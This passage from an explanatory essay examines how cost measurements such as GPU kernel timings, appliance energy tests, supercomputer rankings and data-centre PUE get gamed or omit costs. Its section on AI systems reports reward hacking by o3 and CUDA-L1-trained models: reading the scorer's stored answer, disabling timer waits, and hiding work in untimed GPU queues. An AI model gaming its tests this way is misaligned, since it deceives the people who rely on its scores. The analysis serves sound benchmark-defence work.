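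Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found a real case with the same figures. In the benchmark KernelBench, language models write GPU kernels, small programs that each run one computation on a GPU, to replace code in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The benchmark had timed PyTorch without TF32, a standard hardware mode that speeds up matrix multiplication with little loss of accuracy and can be enabled with one line of code. On Level 2, where each problem chains several operations together, kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average speedup of 1.67. With TF32 enabled in the baseline, the same kernels averaged 0.88. Since these are geometric means, the drop implies that the baseline had become about 1.9 times as fast. Stricter correctness tests then lowered the average to 0.85.

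The corrected figure may be too harsh, though. Zhang and colleagues describe their fix as substituting a new baseline time. If the kernels kept their old times, those that passed matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's standard library may have run it in the slower mode while the baseline used the faster one. The researchers acknowledge that the correction penalises models that delegate work to this library.

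One of the paper's examples adds to the doubt. A GPT-5.5 kernel that combined several steps had a speedup of 0.21, meaning it took almost five times as long as the baseline. The paper attributes this to matrix multiplication taking most of the time, which left little to save. But by the paper's own estimate, the baseline took 0.95 ms and combining the steps could save at most 0.15 ms. That could explain a speedup close to 1, but not such a large slowdown.

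Zhang and colleagues also tested the models in BF16, a less precise number format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. In BF16, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on Level 2, and the same strategy of combining steps gave a speedup of 1.70 on the problem where it had scored 0.21. They didn't use PyTorch with its own compiler as a baseline, partly because the compiler fails on some programs, but they expect it would have made the kernels look worse on the more complex problems. The appropriate baseline depends on what the user would otherwise run.

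### Measuring against a hardware limit

A physical limit might seem a safer baseline, since no software setting can change it. For each of 235 GPU problems, Lin and colleagues estimated the shortest possible running time as

limit = the larger of (operations / peak operations per second) and (bytes moved / peak bytes per second).

Operation counts are much safer here because the formula uses them to find a minimum time, which a real program need not achieve.

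An AI system then tried to speed up the PyTorch reference programs. Its speedups barely correlated (r = 0.10, on logarithmic scales) with how far the new programs remained from the hardware limit. A program could be ten times as fast as the reference and still take more than ten times the minimum time possible on that hardware.

That doesn't make speedup useless, as a little algebra shows:

new time / limit = (reference time / limit) / speedup.

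For any one problem, the reference time and the limit are constants, so a program with a larger speedup is always closer to the limit. The correlation disappears only across problems, because some references are much further from the limit than others. A programmer can use speedup to choose between two programs for the same problem, but not to judge how much faster a program could still get.

Lin and colleagues propose a score that takes the limit into account:

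S = 1 / (1 + (new time − limit)/(baseline time − limit)).

A program that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. To validate the score, the paper compares it with the share of the possible saving that each program achieves, and finds a correlation of 0.98, against 0.81 for speedup. The 0.98 is weak evidence for the score because, when the reference is the baseline, the score is exactly 1/(2 − h), where h is that share, so the two must rise together.

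Another of their figures can't be right as stated. They report that programs with a threefold speedup achieved anything from under 20% to over 80% of the possible saving. But a threefold speedup removes two-thirds of the reference time, and the possible saving can't exceed the full reference time, so these programs must have achieved at least two-thirds of it.

The score's baseline can also change, because Lin and colleagues may replace their unpublished baseline programs with faster ones. If the limit is 50 ms and the baseline takes 100 ms, a program that takes 75 ms scores 0.67. If a later baseline also takes 75 ms, the same program scores 0.5. Even the limit is an estimate. It ignores shortcuts that depend on the values in the data, and a GPU that slows down to avoid overheating may be unable to reach it.

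The program still takes 75 ms throughout. To count as fixed, a cost has to be an absolute quantity like this one, measured under stated conditions. Lin and colleagues record times in milliseconds, with the GPU's clock locked at 1,500 MHz. Anyone who also quotes a speedup should run both programs under the same conditions, give both times, and describe the baseline and its settings. Readers can then recalculate the speedup when someone finds a better baseline.

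A clear boundary would have prevented the programmer's mistake with the second core, because a timer that ran until the complete sorted file was ready would still have shown 100 ms.

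## Do people and AI systems still game a physical meter?

The programmer misled herself when she stopped her timer before the second core had finished. A contractor whose pay depends on the reading might deliberately stop the timer early.

Suppose she pays £10 for every millisecond a contractor takes off the reading. One contractor can make 5 ms of real savings at a cost of £8 per millisecond, for a profit of £10. He can instead spend £50 moving most of the sorting outside the timed period, which lowers the reading by 90 ms and earns him a profit of £850. If she has a one in ten chance of catching him, and would then withhold the fee and fine him, the fine has to exceed £7,500 before honest work is more profitable.

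The calculation would be the same if she paid for good customer reviews instead of milliseconds. Measuring a physical quantity does make her more likely to catch him, because anyone with a second timer can look for the missing 90 ms. But she still pays for the reading, and altering it may still be the cheapest way for him to earn the fee.

He can also cheat without touching the timer. If his program recognises her sample file and looks up a stored answer, it really does finish in 10 ms during the test, but it is slower on customers' files. A better timer would expose tampering, because tampering makes the reading differ from the program's true running time in the test. It would not expose this cheat, because the 10 ms reading is correct and the difference is between the running time in the test and in use.

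### Cars and appliances under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using it to run the pollution controls fully only during those tests. The laboratory instruments measured the cars' emissions correctly, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

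Manufacturers can also design household appliances to run differently during energy tests. ECOS's *Approaches to address circumvention* (2018) quotes a definition of the devices used to do this from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes test standards. The definition covers any part, including software, that changes how an appliance operates during a test and so makes the measurements unrepresentative.

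After the diesel scandal, the EU funded a project called ANTICSS to find out whether appliance makers were doing anything similar. Its laboratories tested 24 models and flagged six, according to Oeko-Institut's *ANTICSS Final Report* (2021). The project picked models it already suspected, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of all appliances cheat. For most models, the laboratories ran the standard test and then repeated it with one suspicious condition changed. The table shows four of the six flagged models.

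| Appliance | Standard test | Changed condition | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 47.2 Wh per place setting | Racks and baskets left as supplied | 60.9 Wh per place setting |
| Washing machine | 0.55 kWh with 5 kg | 6 kg of washing | 0.95 kWh |
| Refrigerator | 169 kWh a year | Display on, as in daily use | 186 kWh a year |
| Oven | 71 litres | Shelf guides left in place | 62 litres |

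The dishwasher's maker told test laboratories, but not customers, to remove the third rack and split the cutlery basket. This made room for 16 place settings instead of 12. The larger load used slightly more energy in total, but much less per place setting. The favourable figure came from increasing the number of place settings, just as a large speedup can come from measuring against a slow baseline.

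The oven's instructions included a recipe for yoghurt that required an empty oven. The standard requires testers to remove any item that the instructions describe as inessential before measuring the volume, so the recipe added 9 litres to the measured volume and improved the efficiency index by about 5%. The refrigerator had a display that switched off after 24 hours without anyone opening the door. Nobody opens the door during the standard test, so the refrigerator's energy use was measured with the display off. Counting the display would have moved the refrigerator down one efficiency class.

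The washing machine is the hardest case to judge. It holds 10 kg, and the standard test uses only 10 kg and 5 kg loads. Washing 6 kg took more energy than washing a full 10 kg load, which used 0.81 kWh. Oeko-Institut couldn't tell whether the machine had a sensor that recognised the exact test loads or was efficient at loads close to them. Testing it with 4.8 and 5.2 kg would help settle that. Either way, the label is a poor guide for someone who usually washes 6 kg.

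EU rules issued since 2019 forbid products that detect a test and automatically change their performance. Laboratory staff altered the dishwasher by hand, on the maker's instructions, so it did not need to detect the test. Oeko-Institut still classed this as circumvention, because the benefit appeared only in the test, and recommended widening the legal definition. It called the other five models borderline, because their benefit might occasionally appear in home use, for example when an owner goes on holiday or makes yoghurt.

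Odd behaviour during a test doesn't prove gaming, though. One television dimmed its screen during the standard test video, which cuts to a new scene every few seconds, and its power fell from about 95 to 85 watts. But its maker had declared 110 watts, which put it in a worse efficiency class than the test would have supported.

Oeko-Institut estimates that the behaviour it found could waste between 395 and 5,982 terajoules of primary energy a year. The range is wide, presumably because nobody knows how many other models behave the same way.

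### Choosing when to measure and what to optimise

People can game a ranking without altering the machine if the rules let them choose how to measure it. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by calculations per second per watt, and its basic rules once let operators average the power over only part of the benchmark run. The benchmark solves a large set of equations, and the processors often draw less power towards the end because they have less work left to do.

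In an invented example, a supercomputer draws 1,000 kW for the first 70 minutes of a 100-minute run and 800 kW for the last 30, an average of 940 kW. An operator who reports only 20 of those last 30 minutes can claim 800 kW, which makes the machine look 17.5% more efficient. Both figures are accurate, but the cost was never fixed, because its definition includes the measurement period and the operator chose that period after seeing the measurements. Requiring an average over the whole run removes that choice.

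Compilers can also improve a score. SPEC, an industry body, publishes a set of programs for comparing processor speeds, one of which converts XML documents into other formats. In a note attached to affected results, SPEC (2023) ruled that a compiler's change was based on prior knowledge of that program's code and data and had "narrow applicability". SPEC stopped publishing results that relied on that change.

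The compiler was Intel's, and ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reports that more than 2,500 published results carry the note. The size of the effect is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* cites an estimate of up to 9% on the overall score for integer programs. That score is the geometric mean of ten programs' results, so a 9% gain from one program alone would require it to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰). ServeTheHome also puts the overall gain below 10%, but it compared two different computers. The newer one, whose compiler lacked the optimisation, was faster on nine of the ten programs and slower on the XML converter.

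The timer was accurate here too, and the converter really did run faster. Buyers would have had no complaint if their own programs had also sped up. One ServeTheHome reader suggested that similar code might well appear in other document converters, which would give the change some legitimate use. Every optimisation helps some programs more than others, so the line between tuning and gaming depends on how many programs benefit outside the test. SPEC can't find that line from the running times, so it has to use judgement.

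### AI systems and the timer

An AI system trained or told to lower a reading is in much the same position as the contractor. In June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which reported reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3 in tests of programming and AI research. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the task. METR found it in 6 of 24 runs of a task to produce a fast GPU kernel, and in all 21 runs of another task scored on running time.

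In one kernel run, o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the system had already calculated, and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so the program produced the right answer in almost no time.

METR added various instructions to the prompt of the running-time task, including one not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. o3 still began most runs with a plan to exploit the scoring. It did so in 14 of the 20 runs where the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. METR also acknowledges that the prompt was somewhat contrived, so o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. It still seems unlikely that o3 had just misunderstood the request, because when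 METR asked it ten times, after it had produced one such plan, whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

METR found reward hacking in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broader set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, the set that includes the running-time task. METR suggests this may be because models could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder. A rate measured on one set of tasks therefore can't predict how often the same model will cheat on another.

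METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, even though they were paid more for higher scores. This comparison makes people look slightly better than it should, because they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing that.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write GPU programs by rewarding it for their speed. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions at once, but the benchmark's timer measured only the main queue. In an early version of the training, 82 of the 250 programs put work in other queues, where it was not counted. The programs appeared to run 18 times as fast as the originals overall. After Li and colleagues made the timer wait for every queue and closed other loopholes, the final programs had a mean speedup of 3.12 and a median of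 1.42.

The two averages give a rough idea of how large the false readings were. If 18 is the mean over all 250 programs, and the 168 that left the timer alone averaged 3.12, the other 82 must have averaged about 48. Those 82, about a third of the programs, would then account for almost nine-tenths of the total apparent speedup.

To guard against noise, Li and colleagues time each program alongside the original for 30 minutes, in random order, and retest any speedup above 3x on a second GPU. But repeating the measurement can't expose a program whose work is hidden from the timer in every run and on every GPU.

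They also cap rewards at 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which limits how much any one result can influence the training. The cap reduces the reward for an exploit without raising the reward for honest work. A false reading large enough to reach the cap is still rewarded at least as much as any honest program.

Other programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check accessed it, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users discovered this exploit, which suggests that a team can miss loopholes even while searching for them.

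The problem persists in SOL-ExecBench, the 2026 benchmark described earlier, where Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of an AI optimiser's submissions as exploits. Many of those submissions gained speed by lowering numerical precision rather than by causing a false time measurement. The rate is weak evidence of whether models have improved since o3, because it counts submissions instead of whole runs and comes from different tasks.

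### Keeping the meter out of reach

The natural response to tampering is to put the meter where the agent can't alter it. The kernel o3 wrote ran inside the scoring program, so it could reach the scoring system's memory and disable the timer's wait for unfinished work. Lin and colleagues instead run each submission in a separate process. They check that nobody has replaced the timing functions, count the running threads and make the timer wait for unfinished work. They also move the data to a new memory address before every timed run, so a program can't use the address to find an answer it stored earlier.

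Some of these defences bring the reading closer to the cost under test but make the test slightly less like ordinary use. Lin and colleagues ban extra queues, although there can be legitimate reasons to run two pieces of work at once. They consider the ban acceptable because the large calculations in language models gain little from running in parallel. Their choice of memory manager can also put programs written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on problems that fill more than half the GPU's memory.

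Even a perfectly secure clock can time a program that does nothing. In one submission to SOL-ExecBench, a first pass did the calculation and left the correct answer in place. The timed runs were supposed to replay a recording of that pass, but the recording was empty. The clock was right that the program finished almost instantly, and the fault was in what the testers accepted as a finished job.

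A secure meter also doesn't help with products that perform well only under test. During the standard appliance tests, a sealed meter at the wall socket would have recorded the same energy figures. The remedy is to vary the test. If the laboratory might choose any load from 3 to 10 kg, a manufacturer gains little by making a washing machine efficient only at 5 kg.

Varying the test also creates problems. A machine tested at 5 kg can't be fairly compared with one tested at 6 kg, so the laboratory has to test each machine at several loads. Oeko-Institut hadn't established that its modified tests gave repeatable results, and said that regulators couldn't yet use them to enforce the law. The laboratories also had to suspect something before they knew what to vary, and someone had to think of the yoghurt recipe, for example, before it could be tested.

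### Timing the complete application

Another approach is to time the whole application that uses the kernel, rather than the kernel alone. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 31 tasks built from changes that developers had made to widely used AI software. It puts each AI-written kernel into the full software, sends requests from an outside program, and measures how long the first word or word fragment of the reply takes to arrive and how quickly the rest follow. It also checks that the language model running on the software still answers as accurately as before.

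Under this arrangement, moving work to another queue no longer helps, because the reply can't arrive until the work is done. The software could go ahead without the result, but then its answers would probably be wrong. The clock runs in a separate process, which the kernel shouldn't be able to alter. Reusing stored results is also hard, because the application calls the kernel thousands of times with changing data.

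These arguments are persuasive for the timing exploits in CUDA-L1, but Huang and colleagues give no measured rate of successful cheating. Their results are also probably a weak test of whether a skilled cheat could get past the defence, because the five models they tested struggled to write working kernels. On average, the models' kernels passed all the unit tests, which check the kernel on its own, in 43% of tasks, and met the full standard for correctness, accuracy and speed in only 19%. Most of the failures the paper describes were ordinary programming mistakes.

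Timing the whole application also makes a kernel's contribution harder to see. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of the response time. Making it twice as fast shortens the response by only 1%, about as much as the timings varied between runs. Making it take twice as long reduces the application's speed to 1/1.02, or 0.9804, of the original, which just passes the benchmark's threshold of 0.98. A developer looking for the fastest kernel would still need to time kernels separately, and would then have to protect that timer from gaming too.

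On the tasks that asked for a faster version of an existing kernel, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 achieved an average speedup of 1.81 in the time to the first piece of the reply, counting only kernels that had passed the unit tests. No other model averaged more than 1.02. Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's high overall average mainly to the small number of correct cases. A small sample can make an average unrepresentative, but it doesn't explain why at least one kernel made the whole application respond so much faster than the experts' version did. The reason may be innocent, such as a delay when the original started up, but finding it would require inspecting the individual runs.

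Even a perfect measurement of the application covers only the requests in the test. A kernel tuned to those requests could be slower on others, much as the washing machine used more energy with a 6 kg load than with either standard test load.

### Readings below the physical limit

Physical costs offer one check that customer reviews don't. Some readings are impossible, and Lin and colleagues use their hardware limit to decide which programs to inspect. One of their problems, taken from a language model called Jamba, involves moving about 126 megabytes and performing about 427 operations for each byte. The GPU can move 8 terabytes a second, so

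- time to move the data = 126 MB / 8 TB per second ≈ 0.016 ms
- time for the arithmetic ≈ 0.06 ms
- limit = the larger of the two ≈ 0.06 ms.

If a program for this problem has a reading of 0.02 ms, something is wrong. Lin and colleagues then review both the program and the limit, because either could be at fault.

The limit ignores the values in the data, so it could flag a legitimate program that Li and colleagues describe. The original program multiplied a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The AI-written version skipped the zeros and multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which made it 64 times as fast.

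Suppose both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, in a 16-bit format. At the speed implied by the Jamba example, the original's arithmetic would take at least about 0.15 ms. The shortcut needs only about 0.008 ms to move its data, so an accurate reading could fall far below that limit. Automatically rejecting every reading below the limit would penalise some of the best programs.

The opposite error is harder to fix. The limit may be lower than any real program can reach, which leaves room for cheating between the limit and a program's actual running time. If a program actually takes ten times the limit, a contractor can hide almost nine-tenths of its running time without triggering an inspection. The audit therefore catches the most extreme readings, presumably including those in CUDA-L1, but misses a contractor who claims a plausible saving.

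An AI system can learn to make plausible claims too, if its training penalises only the exploits that the developers detect. METR warns that this may teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses, and cites some experimental evidence. It suggests responding to each detected exploit by repairing the scoring procedure instead of punishing the model. For a timer, that means making it wait for every queue to finish, as Li and colleagues did, so that hiding work in another queue no longer lowers the reading.

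## What happens to everything the cost does not count?

Repairing the timer ensures that all of a program's work is timed, but a program can still get a real speedup by using up something the timer doesn't measure. Suppose the programmer's timer is perfect, her test matches her customers' use exactly, and nobody cheats. Every reading is then the true running time. The fastest version may still be a bad one, because she also cares about things other than speed.

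### A program that takes all the memory

Her sorting program can save time by keeping more records in memory. In an invented example, with g gigabytes (GB) it takes

20 + 80/g milliseconds.

Her other programs can't use that memory. She thinks that keeping a gigabyte free is worth as much as saving 5 ms, so the full cost to her, expressed in milliseconds, is

20 + 80/g + 5g.

| Memory used | Running time | Full cost to her |
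|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 100 ms | 105 ms |
| 2 GB | 60 ms | 70 ms |
| 4 GB | 40 ms | 60 ms |
| 8 GB | 30 ms | 70 ms |
| 16 GB | 25 ms | 105 ms |
| 32 GB | 22.5 ms | 182.5 ms |

A search for the lowest running time will use all the machine's memory if each extra gigabyte saves any time at all, because memory doesn't count towards the target. It will use the sixteenth gigabyte to save only a third of a millisecond, even though the person running it would have accepted an extra 5 ms to keep that gigabyte free.

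How bad the result is depends on the machine. With 8 GB, she does worse than she could have but much better than when she started. With 16 GB, she is back at 105 ms, and with 32 GB she is far worse off, even though the program has never been faster.

Up to 4 GB, a lower running time goes with a lower full cost, but beyond that the relation reverses, which is extremal Goodhart. Measuring running time directly protected her from this failure only while running time was her whole goal.

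### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a general version of this problem. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes share limited resources, so a state is possible only if

C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0,

where sᵢ is the amount of attribute i and C increases with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, getting more of one attribute means accepting less of another. Each attribute also has a lower limit. A "robot", their word for any AI agent, maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

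The programmer has two attributes, time saved and free memory. Her proxy includes only the time saved, and free memory can't fall below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lower limit. If one were still above its limit, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute. That would improve the proxy, so the optimisation can't have settled. They point out that the final state isn't necessarily bad. On the 8 GB machine, for example, free memory falls to zero and the programmer still gains.

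The second theorem guarantees a loss under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of utility, however low, a low enough limit on that attribute guarantees that fully optimising the proxy leaves utility at or below that level.

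The condition on extreme states usually holds because of diminishing returns. The programmer's second gigabyte of memory saves 40 ms, but her sixteenth saves only a third of a millisecond. If every extra gigabyte saved 10 ms, she would be right to keep using more.

The proof doesn't involve noise, deception or disagreement about values, so it applies to a perfectly measured running time as well as to a survey score. But it only describes where optimisation ends, so it doesn't show how early the harm begins. It also matters whether resources are fully used at the start, because if the programmer's first version wastes both time and memory, a better one may save both.

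### Paying for one task among several

Economists had studied a similar problem thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why home renovation contracts so rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common, can be very disruptive and are easy to measure. Contracts for commercial buildings often do include such incentives.

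In their model, a builder divides his time between finishing quickly and work nobody can measure, such as attention to detail and helpful advice. He will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he spends them, so he will follow the homeowner's wishes. If she offers even a small bonus for speed, he will spend all his time on speed. The model assumes that a job done with no care is worthless to her, so the best contract has no bonus, however precisely the completion date is recorded.

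Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can safely pay for speed because their projects are more standardised, which makes quality easier to specify and check. They mention another explanation, that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would cancel a deadline anyway.

The ban on bonuses is so strict because the builder is indifferent between the two kinds of work. In a more general version of the model, if the measure is exact, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

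B₁ − k · B₂,

where B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an extra hour spent on speed is worth £50 to the homeowner and an extra hour of care is worth £60. If an hour on speed displaces half an hour of care, she should pay £20 for it. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −£10, and she shouldn't reward speed at all. But if working on one task makes the other easier, k is negative and she should pay more than £50.

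The homeowner knows what her contract leaves out but can't measure it, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mainly consider designers who can't list everything they care about. The homeowner can also remove the incentive by paying the builder a fixed wage, and he will still do decent work. A programmer can't do the same, because an automated search with no score has nothing to improve.

She could also borrow the economists' idea of giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For example, the search could tune the sorting routine within a fixed amount of memory, while a colleague decides how much memory the program gets.

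### As fast as possible to Mars

*Goodhart Taxonomy* considers a possible advantage of optimising a simple physical target very hard, despite the problems described so far. Suppose someone has a complicated goal that includes going to Mars, and uses a complicated search to find a plan. Adversaries within the search process might propose building a superintelligent AI that gets the person to Mars but also kills them. If the target is instead to reach Mars as fast as possible, building the AI may take longer than building a rocket, so a plan without the AI would win. With enough optimisation, perhaps no adversary could add anything of its own to a plan without losing to a faster one.

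Garrabrant stresses that this is the only plan he has, not a good one. He expects the fastest plan to include acceleration that humans can't survive and tiny robots that never switch off, so extremal Goodhart would kill the traveller anyway.

A rough calculation shows why acceleration is such a problem. If a ship accelerates at a constant rate for half the journey and brakes at the same rate for the other half, the travel time is

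2 · √(distance / acceleration).

If we ignore fuel and the planets' movement, a journey of 60 million km, roughly the distance to Mars at its closest, takes about 43 hours at the acceleration of gravity on Earth. At a hundred times that acceleration, it takes 4.3 hours, but the passengers would die. Minimising travel time puts no limit on acceleration, because more acceleration always shortens the trip.

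Selecting for speed removes safeguards as well as an adversary's additions, because both take time. If a contractor hides code in the sorting program to copy customers' records, and that code adds 2 ms, his version will lose to an otherwise identical one without it. The search will also drop a check for damaged records if it also adds 2 ms. The hidden code could survive if it ran while the processor was waiting for the disk, since it would then add no time. Running time also doesn't measure whether the program sorts correctly, so people test for that.

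### Memory use in AI-written kernels

KernelBench-Verified, the stricter test of AI-written GPU kernels, found a memory problem like the programmer's. The original benchmark scored kernels on correctness and speed but not memory. Zhang and colleagues measured the peak memory each kernel reserved and found that 28% of the correct kernels by GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, reserved more than the PyTorch version. They warn that a kernel that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory could make an application run out of memory and fail.

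GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of problems with a single operation, but on only 36% of problems with a whole neural network. On the whole-network problems, its correct kernels used about 14% more memory than PyTorch on average (geometric mean).

The paper's results don't establish that the extra memory made these kernels faster, although it describes kernel optimisation as inherently a trade between memory and speed. Zhang and colleagues found that savings in memory and time were partly independent. One kernel by Gemini 3 Flash used 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch but ran at about a quarter of the speed. A GPT-5.5 kernel combined seven steps into one pass, which made it 8.5 times as fast and halved its memory use, because it no longer had to store intermediate results.

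Some of the 28% may therefore be plain waste. Zhang and colleagues generated five kernels for each problem, so a better test would be whether the fastest correct kernel tends to use more memory than the other correct ones. If it does, selecting for speed increases memory use. If not, the models probably just waste memory, which nobody scored.

### Energy that moves from the cooling to the servers

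Cutting a cost inside the boundary can also raise a cost of the same kind just outside it. A data centre uses energy both to run its servers and to cool them. The operator can cut the cooling energy by letting the room get warmer, but the servers' fans then use more energy.

ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, guidance from a US government efficiency programme, gives an illustrative example in which an operator raises the temperature of the air entering the servers from 79°F to 84°F (about 26°C to 29°C). Cooling energy falls by 10%, but server energy rises by 20%, so total energy rises by 80,000 kWh, or 8%. If cooling is the only overhead, those figures imply the following amounts.

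| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 600,000 kWh | 720,000 kWh |
| Cooling | 400,000 kWh | 360,000 kWh |
| Total | 1,000,000 kWh | 1,080,000 kWh |
| Total ÷ servers | 1.67 | 1.50 |

If the operator's target is cooling energy, the saving of 40,000 kWh is real and accurately metered, but the servers use an extra 120,000 kWh that the target does not count. The last row shows power usage effectiveness (PUE), the industry's usual measure of efficiency, for which lower is better. PUE includes the fans' energy but counts it as part of the servers' useful work, so extra fan power improves the score.

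The 20% increase looks high for such a small change in temperature. *Is Hot IT a False Economy?* (Clement, Burdett and colleagues, 2022) cites data from ASHRAE, the engineering society that publishes temperature guidelines for data centres. One common class of server could use up to 20% more power at 35°C, the top of its permitted range, than at 20°C. A newer class showed about half that increase. Even so, in the ENERGY STAR example, an increase of only 6.7% in the servers' energy use would cancel the saving on cooling.

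According to Jon Summers, a professor at the Research Institutes of Sweden quoted by DatacenterDynamics, research there also suggests that cutting cooling energy makes servers use more energy for the same calculations. Clement and colleagues, who work for a server reseller and a related firm, tested several generations of servers in a wind tunnel and then simulated whole data centres. They concluded that higher temperatures could reduce efficiency, depending on the cooling system, the servers and the local climate.

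Microsoft had fans both in its servers and in the equipment that moved air around them, so it designed a data centre module that worked as one large air handler and removed the server fans. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Eliminates Server Fans, Despite PUE Hit* reports that total energy use fell but PUE got worse, because the servers' share of the energy had shrunk. An operator judged on PUE would have had a reason to keep the fans.

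PUE is still a useful target. Clement and colleagues report that the global average fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.59 in 2020, so the overhead for each kilowatt-hour used by the servers fell from 1.5 to 0.59 kWh. They also note that typical operating temperatures have hardly changed, so most of that improvement presumably came from other measures, such as keeping hot and cold air apart. As with the programmer's first few gigabytes, a target can do a lot of good before the omitted costs offset the gains.

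### Widening the boundary

The obvious solution is to count total energy, which would lead an operator to reject the warmer room and accept Microsoft's design. Fan and cooling energy are both measured in kilowatt-hours, so nobody has to judge how much one matters compared with the other.

The boundary can extend as far as the power station. The Data Center Metrics Task Force, a group of US agencies and industry bodies, recommended calculating PUE from source energy, which includes the fuel that power stations burn to produce the electricity. This requires a conversion factor, which engineers can estimate without deciding what anything is worth.

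Reliability is harder to include. ENERGY STAR warns that long periods of high temperature may shorten the life of servers and leave less time to react when the cooling fails. According to Clement and colleagues, ASHRAE found 1.6 times as many server failures at 35°C as at 20°C, whereas Intel reported no increase after running data centres at almost 33°C for eight years. Better data could settle the failure rate, and the operator could then count the energy or money needed to replace failed servers. But if an overheated data centre cuts off a hospital's records for an hour, the harm can't be read from a meter or a price list.

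Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to any proxy that leaves something out, so adding more attributes doesn't remove its guarantee. Its conditions suggest first including or protecting the attributes that can fall a long way and compete with the counted ones for resources, because omitting an attribute does serious damage only when both are true.

Setting a limit can be enough to protect an attribute. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers use restrictions in place of incentives when performance is hard to measure. If the programmer caps memory at 4 GB, the search for the lowest running time ends at her best outcome. Any cap from 2 to 8 GB leaves her at most 10 ms worse off than that outcome.

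### Pricing what the boundary leaves out

She could instead add memory to the target at a price of p milliseconds per gigabyte. The search would then use

√(80/p) gigabytes.

At her own price of 5 ms, that gives 4 GB, and her full cost is 60 ms. If she sets the price four times too low, at 1.25 ms, the search takes 8 GB. If she sets it four times too high, at 20 ms, the search takes 2 GB. Either error raises her full cost to 70 ms. Leaving memory out is the same as setting its price to zero, which raises her full cost to 105 ms on a 16 GB machine, so even a rough price is much better than none.

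Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of sensitivity helps to locate the value judgement. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the utility gained for each unit of resources spent on it. The lower part is a matter of engineering. By running the program, the programmer can find out that a fifth gigabyte would save 4 ms. The upper part depends on what she wants, and no timing will tell her whether 4 ms is worth a gigabyte.

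A market price doesn't fully solve this. If she rents memory, she knows what a gigabyte costs in pounds, but she still has to decide how many pounds a millisecond of a customer's time is worth. A colleague who runs a large database on the same machine might reasonably value memory at 20 ms, and the two could disagree about that value even if all their measurements matched.

The value of a gigabyte can also change as optimisation proceeds. It may be worth little while plenty are free and a great deal when it is the last one keeping the machine from crashing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose that people update the proxy regularly, so that it always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity. At 1 GB, the programmer would set the search to reduce running time, since another gigabyte saves 40 ms. She would stop at about 4 GB, when further time savings are no longer worth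 the memory.

Each step of this kind provably improves matters, provided the robot moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Real systems don't always seem to avoid waste, since the Gemini kernel used more memory and ran slower.

Their other remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. The search could then find a better sorting method but couldn't use a second gigabyte of memory, so the programmer would miss the large early gains from extra memory. The two remedies can be combined by trading only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and holding the rest constant. In their model, this leads to the best possible outcome. They acknowledge that both remedies are hard to apply, particularly when the list of attributes to protect is long and partly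 unknown.

Updating the target also conflicts with the requirement to fix a cost before optimisation starts. If the programmer adds memory use to the cost after seeing the results, she might just be favouring a version she already liked. She can reduce that risk by announcing the new definition before the next round of the search and applying it to every version, including the old winner.

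## Why does pressure on the cost move to the test of correctness?

A sorting program can finish almost instantly by returning an empty file, which has no records out of order. Every target to minimise energy, time or money has this problem, because doing nothing uses none of them. Such a target therefore always needs a correctness constraint. For the sorting program, the output must contain exactly the customer's records, in the right order.

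### Searching among the programs that pass

Write F for the set of correct programs. The programmer wants to

minimise C(x) over all x in F.

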